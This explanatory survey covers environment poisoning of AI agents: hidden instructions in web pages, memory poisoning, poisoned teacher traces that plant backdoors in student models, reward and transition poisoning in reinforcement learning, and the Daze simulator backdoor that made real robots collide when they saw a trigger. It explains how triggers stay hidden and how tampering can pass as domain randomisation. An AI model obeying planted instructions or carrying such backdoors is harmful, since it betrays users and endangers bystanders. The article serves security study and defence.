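# Environment poisoning: attacking AI agents through what they observe in training and in use

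## What an agent observes and how it can be corrupted

In environment poisoning, an attacker alters an AI agent's environment so that the agent carries out, or learns, behaviour the attacker wants. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action, such as a click, a call to a software tool or a shell command. The environment is everything outside the agent that supplies the observations and responds to the actions, such as web pages, inboxes, tool results, or a simulator that stands in for them during training. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on text, and attackers can target these agents with ordinary text.

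### The loop and one poisoned page

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to find the cheapest desk lamp with good reviews. The agent searches a shopping site and opens the product page for one lamp. The lamp's seller has added text to the page, hidden from human visitors, that instructs AI agents to choose this seller's lamps, now and in later tasks, and to recommend them on other sites.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent as working in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation and returns a browser action, which changes the page and so produces the next observation. In the paper's set-up, every observation contains the user's task, the chat history and the addresses of the open pages. It can also include the page in one or more of three forms: a screenshot, the full HTML, or the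 accessibility tree, which is a structured outline of text and controls that browsers build for screen readers.

The page's code and outline can both contain text that the browser never displays, and the lamp seller's instruction is hidden in such text. Korgul and colleagues found that the form of observation made very little difference to how often attacks succeeded. But they planted buttons and links, which also appear in screenshots, so their result does not show whether an agent that works from screenshots alone would be safe from hidden text.

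An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write it as π, a function from an observation *o* to a probability for each possible action *a*. In an agent built on a language model, the policy depends mainly on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trace, or trajectory, is the record of one run, written as the sequence (*o*₁, *a*₁), (*o*₂, *a*₂) and so on to the last step. Once the shopping agent has opened the lamp page, the seller's text is part of the trace, whether or not the agent acts on it. Memory systems store traces and developers train on them, so the text can have effects well beyond the shopping task.

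### Where the effect can lodge

The nearest place to corrupt what an agent observes is the current context, the text available to the model when it chooses its next action. The user's request and the seller's page are both part of that text, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in something it is reading. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them, for example by buying the seller's more expensive lamp. Google contrasts this with direct injection, in which the user of a chatbot types the manipulative prompt. The effect on the agent ends when the session ends and the software discards the context, but the purchase remains.

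Many agents keep a memory of notes, preferences or whole traces from earlier sessions, because the context holds only a limited amount of text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle common to such systems. Before a session, the software retrieves entries relevant to the new request and places them in front of it. After the session, it writes a record of the request, the actions and the observations to memory. Some systems keep the raw record and others extract facts from it, and an extracted "fact" may well present the seller's instruction as a preference of the user. Memory poisoning means getting malicious content into this memory so that it affects later tasks.

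Suppose that a week later the same user asks the agent to join a forum discussion about furnishing a study. Because the request resembles the lamp session, the software retrieves that session, and the agent posts praise for the seller's lamps. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a very similar attack in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, in which the seller offers game-controller skins and the agent posts an unrequested review on Reddit. They required the first task to finish normally so that the user would not suspect anything. A rule that confines an agent to the website of its current task would stop it from posting on the forum while it shops, but the second task gives it a legitimate reason to be there.

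The third place is the weights of a model. Developers improve agents by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular kind of work. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning on traces and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a trace. For each recorded observation, training adjusts the weights to make the recorded action more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader may be a software test or another model with a marking scheme. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, one good trace is enough for supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning needs several attempts at a task with different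 scores, because equal scores don't show which attempt was better.

Developers often collect traces for imitation by having a strong model, the teacher, perform tasks on websites, then train a cheaper model, the student, on what the teacher did. If the teacher opens the lamp page and follows the hidden instruction, the resulting trace pairs the seller's text with the seller's preferred action. Developers usually filter traces for quality, but if this one passes, the student learns to copy it as an example of good shopping. In reinforcement learning, if the grader checks only that the agent bought a well-reviewed lamp, a run that followed the hidden text can earn full marks, and training then strengthens whatever the agent did in that run. The seller needs no access to the training data in either case.

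A student trained this way may acquire a backdoor, learned malicious behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue, the trigger, appears. In the notation of Boisvert and colleagues, the trained policy behaves as a malicious policy π† when the observation contains the trigger *t*, and as the normal policy π* otherwise. A trigger can be a fixed phrase, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, argue for defining it more broadly as any conditional pattern, since researchers have also used themes, long templates and switches of language. It need not look like an instruction. For the lamp student, it might be a harmless-looking slogan that the seller prints on every page, and tests on other sellers' pages would show only a competent shopping agent. Li and colleagues also describe a more general kind of damage, in which fine-tuning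 shifts a model's overall safety behaviour without any trigger.

The student model stays corrupted after the page is removed. Boisvert and colleagues treat this persistence as the main difference from a one-off injection, and in their experiments, training on poisoned traces made students far more likely to carry out the planted action. Zou and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such pages could also affect a model's weights because developers train language models on text collected from the web. This would be closer to static dataset poisoning, in which an attacker places corrupted examples in a fixed training set. The page itself would be the training example, so no agent would have to visit it and act.

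### Counting successes

Studies of these attacks often report two percentages. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent performs the attacker's action, and the task success rate is the share in which it completes the user's task. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when both are high, because a developer who checks only the task success rate sees a model that seems to work.

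Attack success rates from different experiments are seldom comparable because researchers count different events. Korgul and colleagues count a click on a planted button or link. Zou and colleagues count the malicious action at any step of the second task. *MemoryDojo* separates an agent's immediate response to poisoned content from its behaviour in later sessions. The lamp page would therefore have a different success rate in each study.

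An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. Korgul and colleagues tested six models, all since superseded. GPT-5 completed 89% of tasks when no attack was present and clicked the planted element in 13% of attacked runs. Llama 4 Maverick clicked it in 17% of attacked runs but completed only 22% of the tasks. Its low attack success rate is much weaker evidence of resistance, since an agent that gets stuck may never get far enough to be misled. In 639 of the 3,780 attacked runs across all six models, the agent met the injected text and then ran out of steps.

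### Who can write to an environment

The lamp seller needs only a seller's account. *ToolHazard* (2026) describes this position as access to "attacker-writable" state, meaning emails, documents, database records or tool outputs that can reach the agent's observations. The attacker can change this content but not the user's request, the system's instructions, the tools' code or the model.

Many people have that much access on large websites. Korgul and colleagues chose copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork for their tests because these sites have many fields that users can edit, including reviews, posts and biographies. In one of their examples, the attacker writes in the location field of a calendar event. A forum user could do the same in any comment, even if the site's owner is honest.

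The owner of a web domain controls whole pages, including the parts that browsers do not display. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found a fake documentation page for a programming library, with instructions for coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a bogus licence key. To learn how common such pages are, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for known injection phrases. A language model sorted the candidates and people checked the results. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to shape AI summaries, or promotion of the site's own business. Attempts at theft or sabotage were few and crude, but detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan probably undercounts injections, because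 the archive leaves out most social media and a search for known phrases misses new ones.

Businesses have already targeted the memory of AI assistants too. In February 2026 Microsoft reported 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, which it found in links in email traffic over 60 days. The prompts were meant to make assistants store a company as a trusted source. Unlike the lamp page, which an assistant comes across while browsing, this text arrives as the user's own request, because the user clicks a link that fills in the assistant's prompt box.

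A tool's provider controls what it returns to the agent, whether the tool looks up stock, converts a price or logs a transaction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an attacker can also place instructions in a tool's name or description, which the agent reads when it decides what to call. A false result is hard to check without a second source, and *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) assumes the agent has none.

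Simulator developers can influence an agent's weights most directly. Laboratories train agents on imitation websites and office programs, and Barber and Denain found that many of these come from specialised start-ups, data vendors, and software companies that model their own products. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. The supplier of a simulated shop decides what each page contains and what each click does, and often supplies the grader too. The lamp seller, by contrast, can affect the weights only if some developer's trace-collecting agent happens to visit the shop. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried about poor quality and about models that earn high scores without doing the task. Their account doesn't mention sabotage by suppliers, so for now it is a risk implied by the arrangement rather than a documented practice.

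### History of the term

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, used the term for an attack on reinforcement learning. Their environment is a mathematical object with four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the transition dynamics, which are the probabilities that an action leads from one state to the next. According to the paper, earlier poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning had altered only rewards. Their attack altered either the rewards or the dynamics during training, so that the agent would learn a policy chosen by the attacker. In the lamp shop, such an attacker would change the score that a purchase earns or the page that follows a click, without hiding any text.

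In 2025, Boisvert and colleagues used "environment poisoning" to describe hostile pages and tools that a teacher model encounters while collecting traces, and presented this as a new kind of attack. The term was already five years old, but the mechanism was different because the attacker uses text to manipulate the teacher, and the student model learns the resulting behavior. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) follows their usage and lists environment poisoning among attacks on training, separately from memory poisoning in deployed agents.

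Other writers use "environment poisoning" for attacks that don't involve training. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*, apply it to deployed agents that encounter malicious instructions in web pages or retrieved documents. *ToolHazard* calls similar attacks "environment-side attacks", and *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* calls them "adversarial environmental injection". Usage of "memory poisoning" also varies. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, it means that the attacker manipulates the agent's memory directly, but in the attack that Zou and colleagues describe, the attacker only writes text on a web page and the agent stores it.

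This reference covers all three uses of "environment poisoning": altered rewards and dynamics, hostile content during trace collection, and hostile content shown to deployed agents. It always specifies which one is meant.

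## Teaching a chosen policy by altering rewards and transitions

The 2020 work that introduced the term treats environment poisoning as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to an environment that makes their chosen policy the best one. Later that year, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended the method so that one attack could alter rewards and transitions together. The agent still works as designed, but it finds the best policy for the environment the attacker has altered.

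### The environment as a Markov decision process

These papers model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Rakhsha and colleagues write it as M = (S, A, R, P, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, R(s, a) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today.

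The value V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows that policy. Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action *a* first and follows the policy afterwards. If Q(s, a) is higher than V(s) for some action, the agent can do better than the policy by taking that action in *s*.

The papers compare whole policies using a score ρ, which averages a policy's rewards across states, weighted by how often it visits each one. When γ is below 1, the score is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted total reward. When γ equals 1, it is the average reward per step, which suits tasks with no natural end, such as managing a warehouse's stock.

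### The attacker's problem

The attacker has a target policy π† and replaces the true environment M with a poisoned one, M̂, that has the same states and actions but rewards R̂ and transitions P̂. The attack succeeds if

ρ(π†, M̂) ≥ ρ(π, M̂) + ε for every other policy π.

The target policy must outperform every other policy in the poisoned environment by at least the margin ε. A larger margin makes an agent that settles for a nearly optimal policy more likely to adopt the target.

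With two actions and 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, too many for an attacker to check this inequality for each one. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only needs to check the target's neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, and there are only 100 of them in this example.

Among all the environments that satisfy the inequality, the attacker looks for the one with the lowest cost:

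Cost = [ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ( Cᵣ · |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| + Cₚ · Σₛ′ |P̂(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)| )^q ]^(1/q)

The first term in the round brackets is the change in the reward for one state and action. The second adds up the changes in the probabilities of all possible next states. The weights Cᵣ and Cₚ set how heavily each kind of change counts. The exponent *q* determines how the formula combines the changes across the environment. When *q* = 1, it adds them up, and as *q* grows towards infinity, only the largest one matters. The attacker also must not cut any transition probability below a small fraction δ of its original value, so that every state stays reachable.

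Attack cost serves as a proxy for stealth, on the assumption that smaller changes are harder to notice. However, the formula does not model a detector, and a developer might well notice a small change in a state the agent visits often but miss a large one in a state it rarely visits.

### An illustration

In an invented example, an agent has two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0.8, both return the agent to the same state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Choosing A forever gives a total discounted reward of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and choosing B forever gives 8, so the agent learns to choose A.

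The attacker wants B and leaves the rewards alone. With probability *p*, the attacker sends the agent, after it takes A, to an empty state that pays nothing for one step and then leads back. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choosing B forever is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.
2. The empty state is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, if the agent chooses B after it returns.
3. Choosing A once and B from then on is worth 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − p) × 8 + p × 7.2] = 8.2 − 0.72p.
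4. B is the better choice when 8.2 − 0.72p falls below 8, which happens when *p* is above 0.2 / 0.72, or about 28 per cent.

Comparing B with a single switch to A is enough, because if switching once doesn't benefit the agent, switching permanently doesn't either. B is the better choice in the altered environment, where action A still gives a reward of 1 every time and every reward the agent sees is genuine.

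The attacker could instead lower A's reward by slightly more than 0.2. With the weights from Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations (Cᵣ = 3 and Cₚ = 1), this has an attack cost of about 0.6, compared with about 0.56 for diverting A. The formula counts the 0.28 of shifted probability twice, once for the state that loses it and once for the state that gains it. With equal weights, changing the reward would have a much lower attack cost than diverting A.

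Diversion can also fail altogether. If the reward for B were only 0.5, choosing B forever would be worth 5. Even if A led to the empty state every time, choosing A once and B from then on would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 5.05, so the agent would still prefer A.

### When an attack is possible and what it costs

An attacker who can change rewards without limit can always succeed by lowering the reward of every unwanted action far enough. Rakhsha and colleagues calculated the necessary reduction for an attack that leaves the target actions' rewards unchanged. For action *a* in state *s*, the reduction is the score of the neighbour policy that uses *a* there, minus the target's score, plus ε, all divided by the share of time that the neighbour spends in *s*. If the result is negative, no change is needed. A reward in a rarely visited state has little effect on the score, so these states need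 larger changes.

These reductions, which the paper calls χ, also give bounds on the size of the smallest reward change that succeeds. It is at most as large as all the reductions applied together, and at least α/2 times the largest one. The number α measures how much the possible next states overlap between different states and actions. In the four-state environment of the simulations, α is 0.1, so if size means the largest single change, the upper bound is 20 times the lower. The bounds show what makes a large change necessary, but they are too far apart to predict its size closely.

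Transition poisoning has no such guarantee of success. The attacker can change how often the agent reaches a state but not the reward there, so if all states give nearly the same reward, changing the transitions doesn't help. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that an attack is possible if the target policy's immediate reward plus its expected future reward exceeds what the agent would get from the unwanted action followed by the worst state, by enough to cover the margin. This condition requires a larger excess if the agent takes a long time to travel between states under the target policy. Their proof constructs the attack by redirecting unwanted actions towards the state with the lowest value under the target policy, like the empty state in the illustration.

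For an attack that changes both rewards and transitions, Rakhsha and colleagues compare how much each kind of change lowers an action's Q per unit of attack cost. Changing rewards lowers it by 1/Cᵣ. Diverting the agent from a good state to the worst one lowers it by γ/(2Cₚ) times the difference in value between the two states. In the illustration these come to 0.33 and 0.36, which is why diversion had a slightly lower cost. The attack behind their upper bound changes transitions for as long as this lowers Q more per unit of cost, then makes up the rest by changing rewards.

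Reward poisoning is also no longer guaranteed to work once the changes are limited. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) capped the change at each step and derived two thresholds for an agent that uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of Q for every state and action. For the illustration, their formulas give thresholds of 0.01 and 0.19. The agent eventually learns A despite the attack if the cap is below 0.01, and the attacker can enforce B if it is above 0.19. The formulas don't determine the outcome for caps between those values. Both thresholds rise with the gap in Q between the best action and the other actions, so an environment is harder to poison when the right action is clearly better.

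*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether an environment is vulnerable to reward poisoning when its rewards and transitions are linear functions of a list of features. In such an environment, an attacker cannot freely lower one action's reward, because the rewards of actions with similar features change too. The environment is vulnerable if some bounded set of false rewards leaves the target actions' rewards unchanged and still makes each of those actions the best. If no such set exists, the total change the attacker makes to rewards has to grow in proportion to the length of training, even against a learner with no defences.

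The researchers tried the test on three simulated control tasks, with targets such as making a running robot go backwards. The attacks achieved their goal in 97% to 100% of the environments marked vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those marked robust. But the test ran on a learned approximation of each task, so a "robust" result does not guarantee that the original task is robust. The approximation also varied from trial to trial, so the same task could be marked vulnerable in one trial and robust in another.

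### Planners and online learners

A planner receives a complete model of the environment and calculates the best policy from it, so the attacker falsifies the model once, before the planner starts. An online learner doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities at first and learns from the reward and next state that follow each action. The attacker therefore has to intervene during training, replacing the reward or the next state with one drawn from the poisoned environment.

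For online learners, Rakhsha and colleagues measure the average mismatch, which is the share of steps on which the learner departs from the target policy, and the average size of the alterations over time. The attack that needs the least alteration against a planner can need much more against an online learner. If it changes what happens after a target action, the attacker must keep making that change for as long as the learner follows the target policy. They therefore restrict the online attack to unwanted actions. In the illustration, the attacker interferes only with A, so once the agent settles on B there is almost nothing left to alter. The restriction also makes the optimisation much easier, because it splits into a separate small problem for each unwanted action in each state.

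The guarantee for this attack depends on the learner's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. When γ = 1, the expected average mismatch after T steps is at most

(μ / εT) × (expected regret + 2 × the largest absolute value of V under π†),

where μ is the largest share of time that any neighbour policy spends in the state where it differs from the target. For a good learner, regret grows more slowly than T, so the mismatch shrinks towards zero and the average cost shrinks with it. The faster the agent learns, the cheaper it is to mislead.

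### The simulations

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks in two small environments. The first is a chain of four states in which the agent moves left or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands in a random state. The reward is 0.5 in two states and −0.5 in a third, and the experimenters varied the fourth state's reward between −5 and 5. The target policy is to always move right. The second environment is a navigation task with nine states.

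Against a planner with γ = 0.99, every attack that could change rewards succeeded, at a cost that rose with ε. In the chain, changing transitions alone became impossible once ε exceeded 0.75. In the original paper, which used average reward, the limit was 0.85. The joint attack could be much cheaper than either kind of change alone, but it took far longer to compute:

| What the attacker may change | Time to compute, 4 states | Time to compute, 100 states |
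|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 126.97 s |
| Both, for any action | 8.35 s | 273.20 s |
| Both, for unwanted actions only | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

In the online tests, the attack that tampered only with actions outside the target policy made both learners follow that policy with little tampering. Without this restriction, the total amount of tampering kept rising in proportion to time. The average mismatch with the target policy kept falling for the learner that used UCRL, an algorithm with a proven limit on its regret. It levelled off for the learner that used Q-learning with a fixed rate of random exploration, because that learner never stopped trying other actions.

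Rakhsha and colleagues conclude that an attacker can "easily succeed" in teaching any target policy under mild conditions, and call this a significant threat in practice. The simulations give good support for the formulas, but they are weak evidence about practical threats because real environments are rarely small enough for anyone to list their states and transition probabilities.

### Attackers who do not know the environment

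The attacker in these papers knows the true rewards and transitions but not the agent's learning algorithm. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) calls such attackers "omniscient" and objects that real environments are usually unknown or too complex. The objection is weaker when the attacker supplies the training simulator, because the supplier wrote its rules. Daze, a later attack that does not change the reward, assumes such a malicious simulator.

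An outsider such as a marketplace seller knows much less. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack for such outsiders, called U2. Its example is a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews. U2 targets a series of learners that train one after another in the same environment. For the first few, the attacker replaces every reward with the result of a coin flip. No action is then clearly better than another, and a competent learner has to try them all to find that out. The attacker learns how the environment behaves by observing these trials, then works out a reward change that would succeed in every environment consistent with those observations and applies it to the remaining learners.

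They proved that with enough learners the average cost comes close to that of an attacker who knew everything from the start. But U2 still needs competent learners and a finite environment in which every policy reaches every state. Coin-flip rewards would also be easy to notice for anyone who looked at the early learners' results.

Other researchers dropped the assumption for attacks on transitions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, argue that attackers often can't reach rewards because the agent computes them internally, as a robot does from its own sensors. They trained an attack on a stand-in agent and transferred it to a victim whose algorithm they treated as unknown, but they still needed a model of the environment. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, removed that requirement. Their attacker can change only physical settings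 such as gravity and friction, and it uses a neural network to infer how the victim is responding from the victim's recorded behaviour. The attack performed about as well as the 2021 version on a grid-world navigation task, and it also worked on a control task with continuous states.

Xu, Qu and Rabinovich assume that the victim doesn't suspect anything. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) considers a victim that knows the attacker's strategy. The attacker picks the false transition probabilities at random, so the victim cannot work out the true ones exactly.

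### Imperfect learners and attacks through another agent

All the guarantees so far depend on the agent optimising well. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied how far the victim could fall short of the best policy and found that worse learners were harder to force into a target policy. The attacker has to make the target better than other policies by a wider margin before a weak learner reliably picks it.

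One kind of attacker controls a second agent that shares the environment during training and changes how that agent behaves, without editing rewards or transitions directly. In a simple example, the second agent plays *a* or *b*, and the victim earns 1 for matching it, 0 for a mismatch and a fixed amount *r* for abstaining. The second agent normally plays *a*, so the victim learns to play *a*. If the attacker wants the victim to abstain, the best it can do is make the second agent play *a* and *b* equally often, but the victim still earns 0.5 on average by guessing. The attack can therefore work only if *r* is at least 0.5 + ε, whereas an attacker with access to the rewards could raise *r* above 1.

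In larger environments, deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Mohammadi and colleagues' search method still found workable attacks in several simulations. In one, the victim managed a warehouse and the attacker controlled only how many items customers ordered. This was enough to teach the victim the target policy, which was to restock to seven items whenever the stock fell below that level.

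## A malicious simulator that never touches the reward

The attacks of 2020 teach an agent a whole policy, so anyone who watched the trained agent long enough would see it behave wrongly. A backdoor is harder to notice because the agent does its job until the trigger appears. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simulator's developer can plant a backdoor without changing or even seeing the rewards, using an attack called Daze.

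### What the simulator's developer controls

Trial and error on real robots is expensive and can be dangerous, so people usually train agents in simulation, often with software or cloud services that someone else provides. Popular physics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take an action and return the next state. The user's code then calculates the reward from that state, for example by measuring how far a robot has moved towards its goal. The simulator's developer never sees the reward, and can't count on knowing the task either, because people use one simulator for many tasks.

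Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning need much more access. TrojDRL, from 2019, shows the agent a trigger during training and replaces its reward with +1 if it takes the attacker's target action and −1 if it does anything else. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) presents two small environments in which fixed rewards like these fail. In one, the agent gets more reward in the long run by ignoring the trigger. In the other, the bonus makes a slow route more rewarding than a fast one, so the agent gets worse at its ordinary task. The paper's own attack, also called SleeperNets, adjusts the rewards after an episode has finished to cancel out the later consequences of the target action. The attacker has to break into the machine that runs the training to do this.

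In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) pointed out that these attacks use rewards far outside an environment's normal range and fail once the victim enforces that range. Their own attack, Q-Incept, keeps rewards within the range but still needs to read them to identify which actions led to good results. None of the three attacks works if the victim computes rewards where the attacker can't access them.

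### How ignoring the trigger becomes expensive

Daze changes only what the agent observes and what happens after the agent chooses an action. On most steps the simulator behaves normally, but with a small probability that the attacker sets, it adds the trigger to the observation. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and shows the same observation again, without advancing the simulation. The agent then chooses as if it had never seen the trigger.

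If the agent responds with any other action, the simulator ignores its choices for the next few steps and carries out random actions instead. Rathbun and colleagues call the agent "dazed" during these steps, which the simulator marks in the observations, for instance by adding noise. In games with a short list of possible actions, they used eight random steps. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the number of random steps grows with the distance between the agent's action and the target, which helps the agent find the target gradually.

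Suppose a normal step earns 1 and a random step earns 0.2 on average. Eight random steps then earn 1.6 instead of 8, so an agent that ignores the trigger loses 6.4. If it takes the target action instead, the world stands still for only one step. Even if that step earned no reward, the agent would collect 7 over the same eight steps, 5.4 more than if it had ignored the trigger.

The user's reward code works correctly and gives the random movements a low score because they are bad at the task. The transition attacks of 2020 also punished unwanted actions, by diverting the agent to a bad state, but the attacker needed to know the rewards to find such a state. The Daze attacker doesn't need to know which task the victim has chosen, because random action is a poor strategy in almost any task.

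### Why the best policy includes the backdoor

Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems about the poisoned environment, which they model as a Markov decision process. The proofs assume that random action is never optimal. More exactly, if a policy does no better than random choice in some state, another policy beats random choice in every state and earns more from every starting point. The proofs also assume that the trigger never appears in normal states.

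The first theorem is that every optimal policy in the poisoned environment takes the target action whenever it sees the trigger. An agent that always does this never loses control of its actions, so it can earn as much as it could in an environment with no punishment. A policy that sometimes ignored the trigger could be optimal only if it earned just as much while acting randomly part of the time, which contradicts the assumption.

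The second theorem shows that the same policy is also optimal in all normal states of the original environment. This follows from the first theorem, because an optimal policy never gets dazed. Everything that happens to it therefore follows the simulator's honest rules, and a policy that wasn't the best under those rules couldn't be the best in the poisoned environment. Together, the theorems mean that a user who trains an agent to do its real task as well as possible in this simulator also trains it to obey the trigger.

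The assumption can fail in some states. For example, if two routes to a destination are equally long, choosing between them at random does no harm. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack still works as long as the random steps might take the agent to a state where its choice matters. If its choices mattered in no state, random steps would not punish it, just as transition poisoning fails when every state gives nearly the same reward.

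The theorems describe optimal policies, but practical training often produces policies that are far from optimal. In the experiments, an unpoisoned agent on the Half Cheetah running task reached an average return of 1,736 with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and 14,352 with another algorithm, TD3. The PPO agents were far from optimal, so only experiments can show whether they learn the backdoor.

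### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues trained PPO agents on three MuJoCo tasks and four Atari games, and averaged the results over five training runs. In MuJoCo, the trigger appeared on 1% of steps, and the target action set every control to −1, which makes the simulated robot fall over or stop. An attack counted as successful if every control was within 0.2 of its target. In the Atari games, the trigger appeared on 0.3% of steps, and the target action was a single move, such as doing nothing. The middle columns of the table give the attack success rates, and the last two give the average return when no trigger is present.

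| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept | Return after Daze | Return, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | not tested | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | not tested | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | not tested | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Qbert | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100% | 100% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 95.7% | 100% | 99.2% | 480 | 380 |
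| Pacman | 99.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 466 | 477 |

Returns with and without Daze differ by no more than the usual variation between training runs, so ordinary performance does not reveal the attack.

Daze's large lead on the MuJoCo tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for discrete actions. Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous actions by making the altered reward depend on the distance from the target, and they suggest that reward attacks may need better adaptations. They left out Q-Incept because adapting it would be a research project of its own. In the fairer Atari comparison, SleeperNets succeeded every time with full access to the rewards, and Daze came within three percentage points of it without any access.

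The poisoning rates also leave out the random steps agents take while dazed. On Half Cheetah, these made up another 2% of training, twice the share of steps that showed the trigger. In the other two MuJoCo tasks and all the Atari games, they added 0.3% or less. The share generally shrinks during training, because an agent that has learned the target action no longer gets punished.

The length of the punishment matters more than how often the trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues tested this on Hopper with the trigger on 1% of steps, and the attack's success rate rose from 40% to 96% as they raised the setting that controls the punishment's length from 1 to 16. Showing the trigger on 2% of steps gave worse results at every setting and, with the longest punishment, cut the agent's normal return by about a third.

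Daze doesn't depend on a particular training algorithm, though its success rate varies between algorithms. With TD3, it succeeded in at least 99.5% of cases on all three MuJoCo tasks. Rathbun and colleagues think this is because TD3 learns a value for the dazed states, and so more directly penalizes the action that led to them. With DQN, an older algorithm, the success rate on Breakout was 74% at the original poisoning rate and rose to 90% when the trigger appeared on 1% of steps.

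The MuJoCo trigger was an extra number that the simulator added to the end of the state. This kept the comparison between attacks simple, but outsiders can't normally add a number to the internal readings of a robot in use. These results show that agents learn the backdoor, but not that anyone could activate it. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) argues that triggers from an agent's natural range of observations are a greater threat because attackers can activate them more easily. The Atari trigger, a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, is also artificial, but the robot experiments used a physical object.

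### Transfer to two robots

In the first robot task, Rathbun and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to wait at a junction until another robot had crossed, and the target action was to accelerate. In the second task, a larger Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away, and the target action was to speed forward while turning sharply left. Both robots observed their surroundings with a depth camera. The trigger was a plus-shaped object, which the simulator showed at slightly different sizes and positions during training. In the laboratory, the researchers cut the shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

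In simulation, the attack succeeded 92% of the time at the junction and 93% in the delivery task. The researchers then moved the poisoned policies to the real robots. Without the foam shape, the TurtleBot waited and crossed safely, and the Fetch robot delivered the ball. With the shape in view, the TurtleBot drove into the other robot, in one case after it had begun to stop. The Fetch robot spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

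As far as Rathbun and colleagues know, this was the first time a reinforcement-learning backdoor had transferred from a simulator to real robots. The evidence is videos and speed recordings from a few runs, with no success rate for the physical tests. The real rooms also closely matched the simulated ones in size and had plain walls to keep out background objects. The experiment shows that transfer can happen, but not how reliable a trigger would be on a busy street.

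### Why the tampering is hard to spot

A user who watched the training closely would see strange shapes in the camera image, bursts of noise and actions that don't have their usual effect. All of these also occur in domain randomisation, a standard technique in which developers vary a simulator's images and physics, and sometimes disturb the agent's actions, so that the policy can cope with the real world. The depth camera on the researchers' robot sometimes returned blank patches when it faced bright objects, and a simulator could reasonably imitate that fault. A malicious developer could therefore present the trigger, the noise and the random actions as part of domain randomisation.

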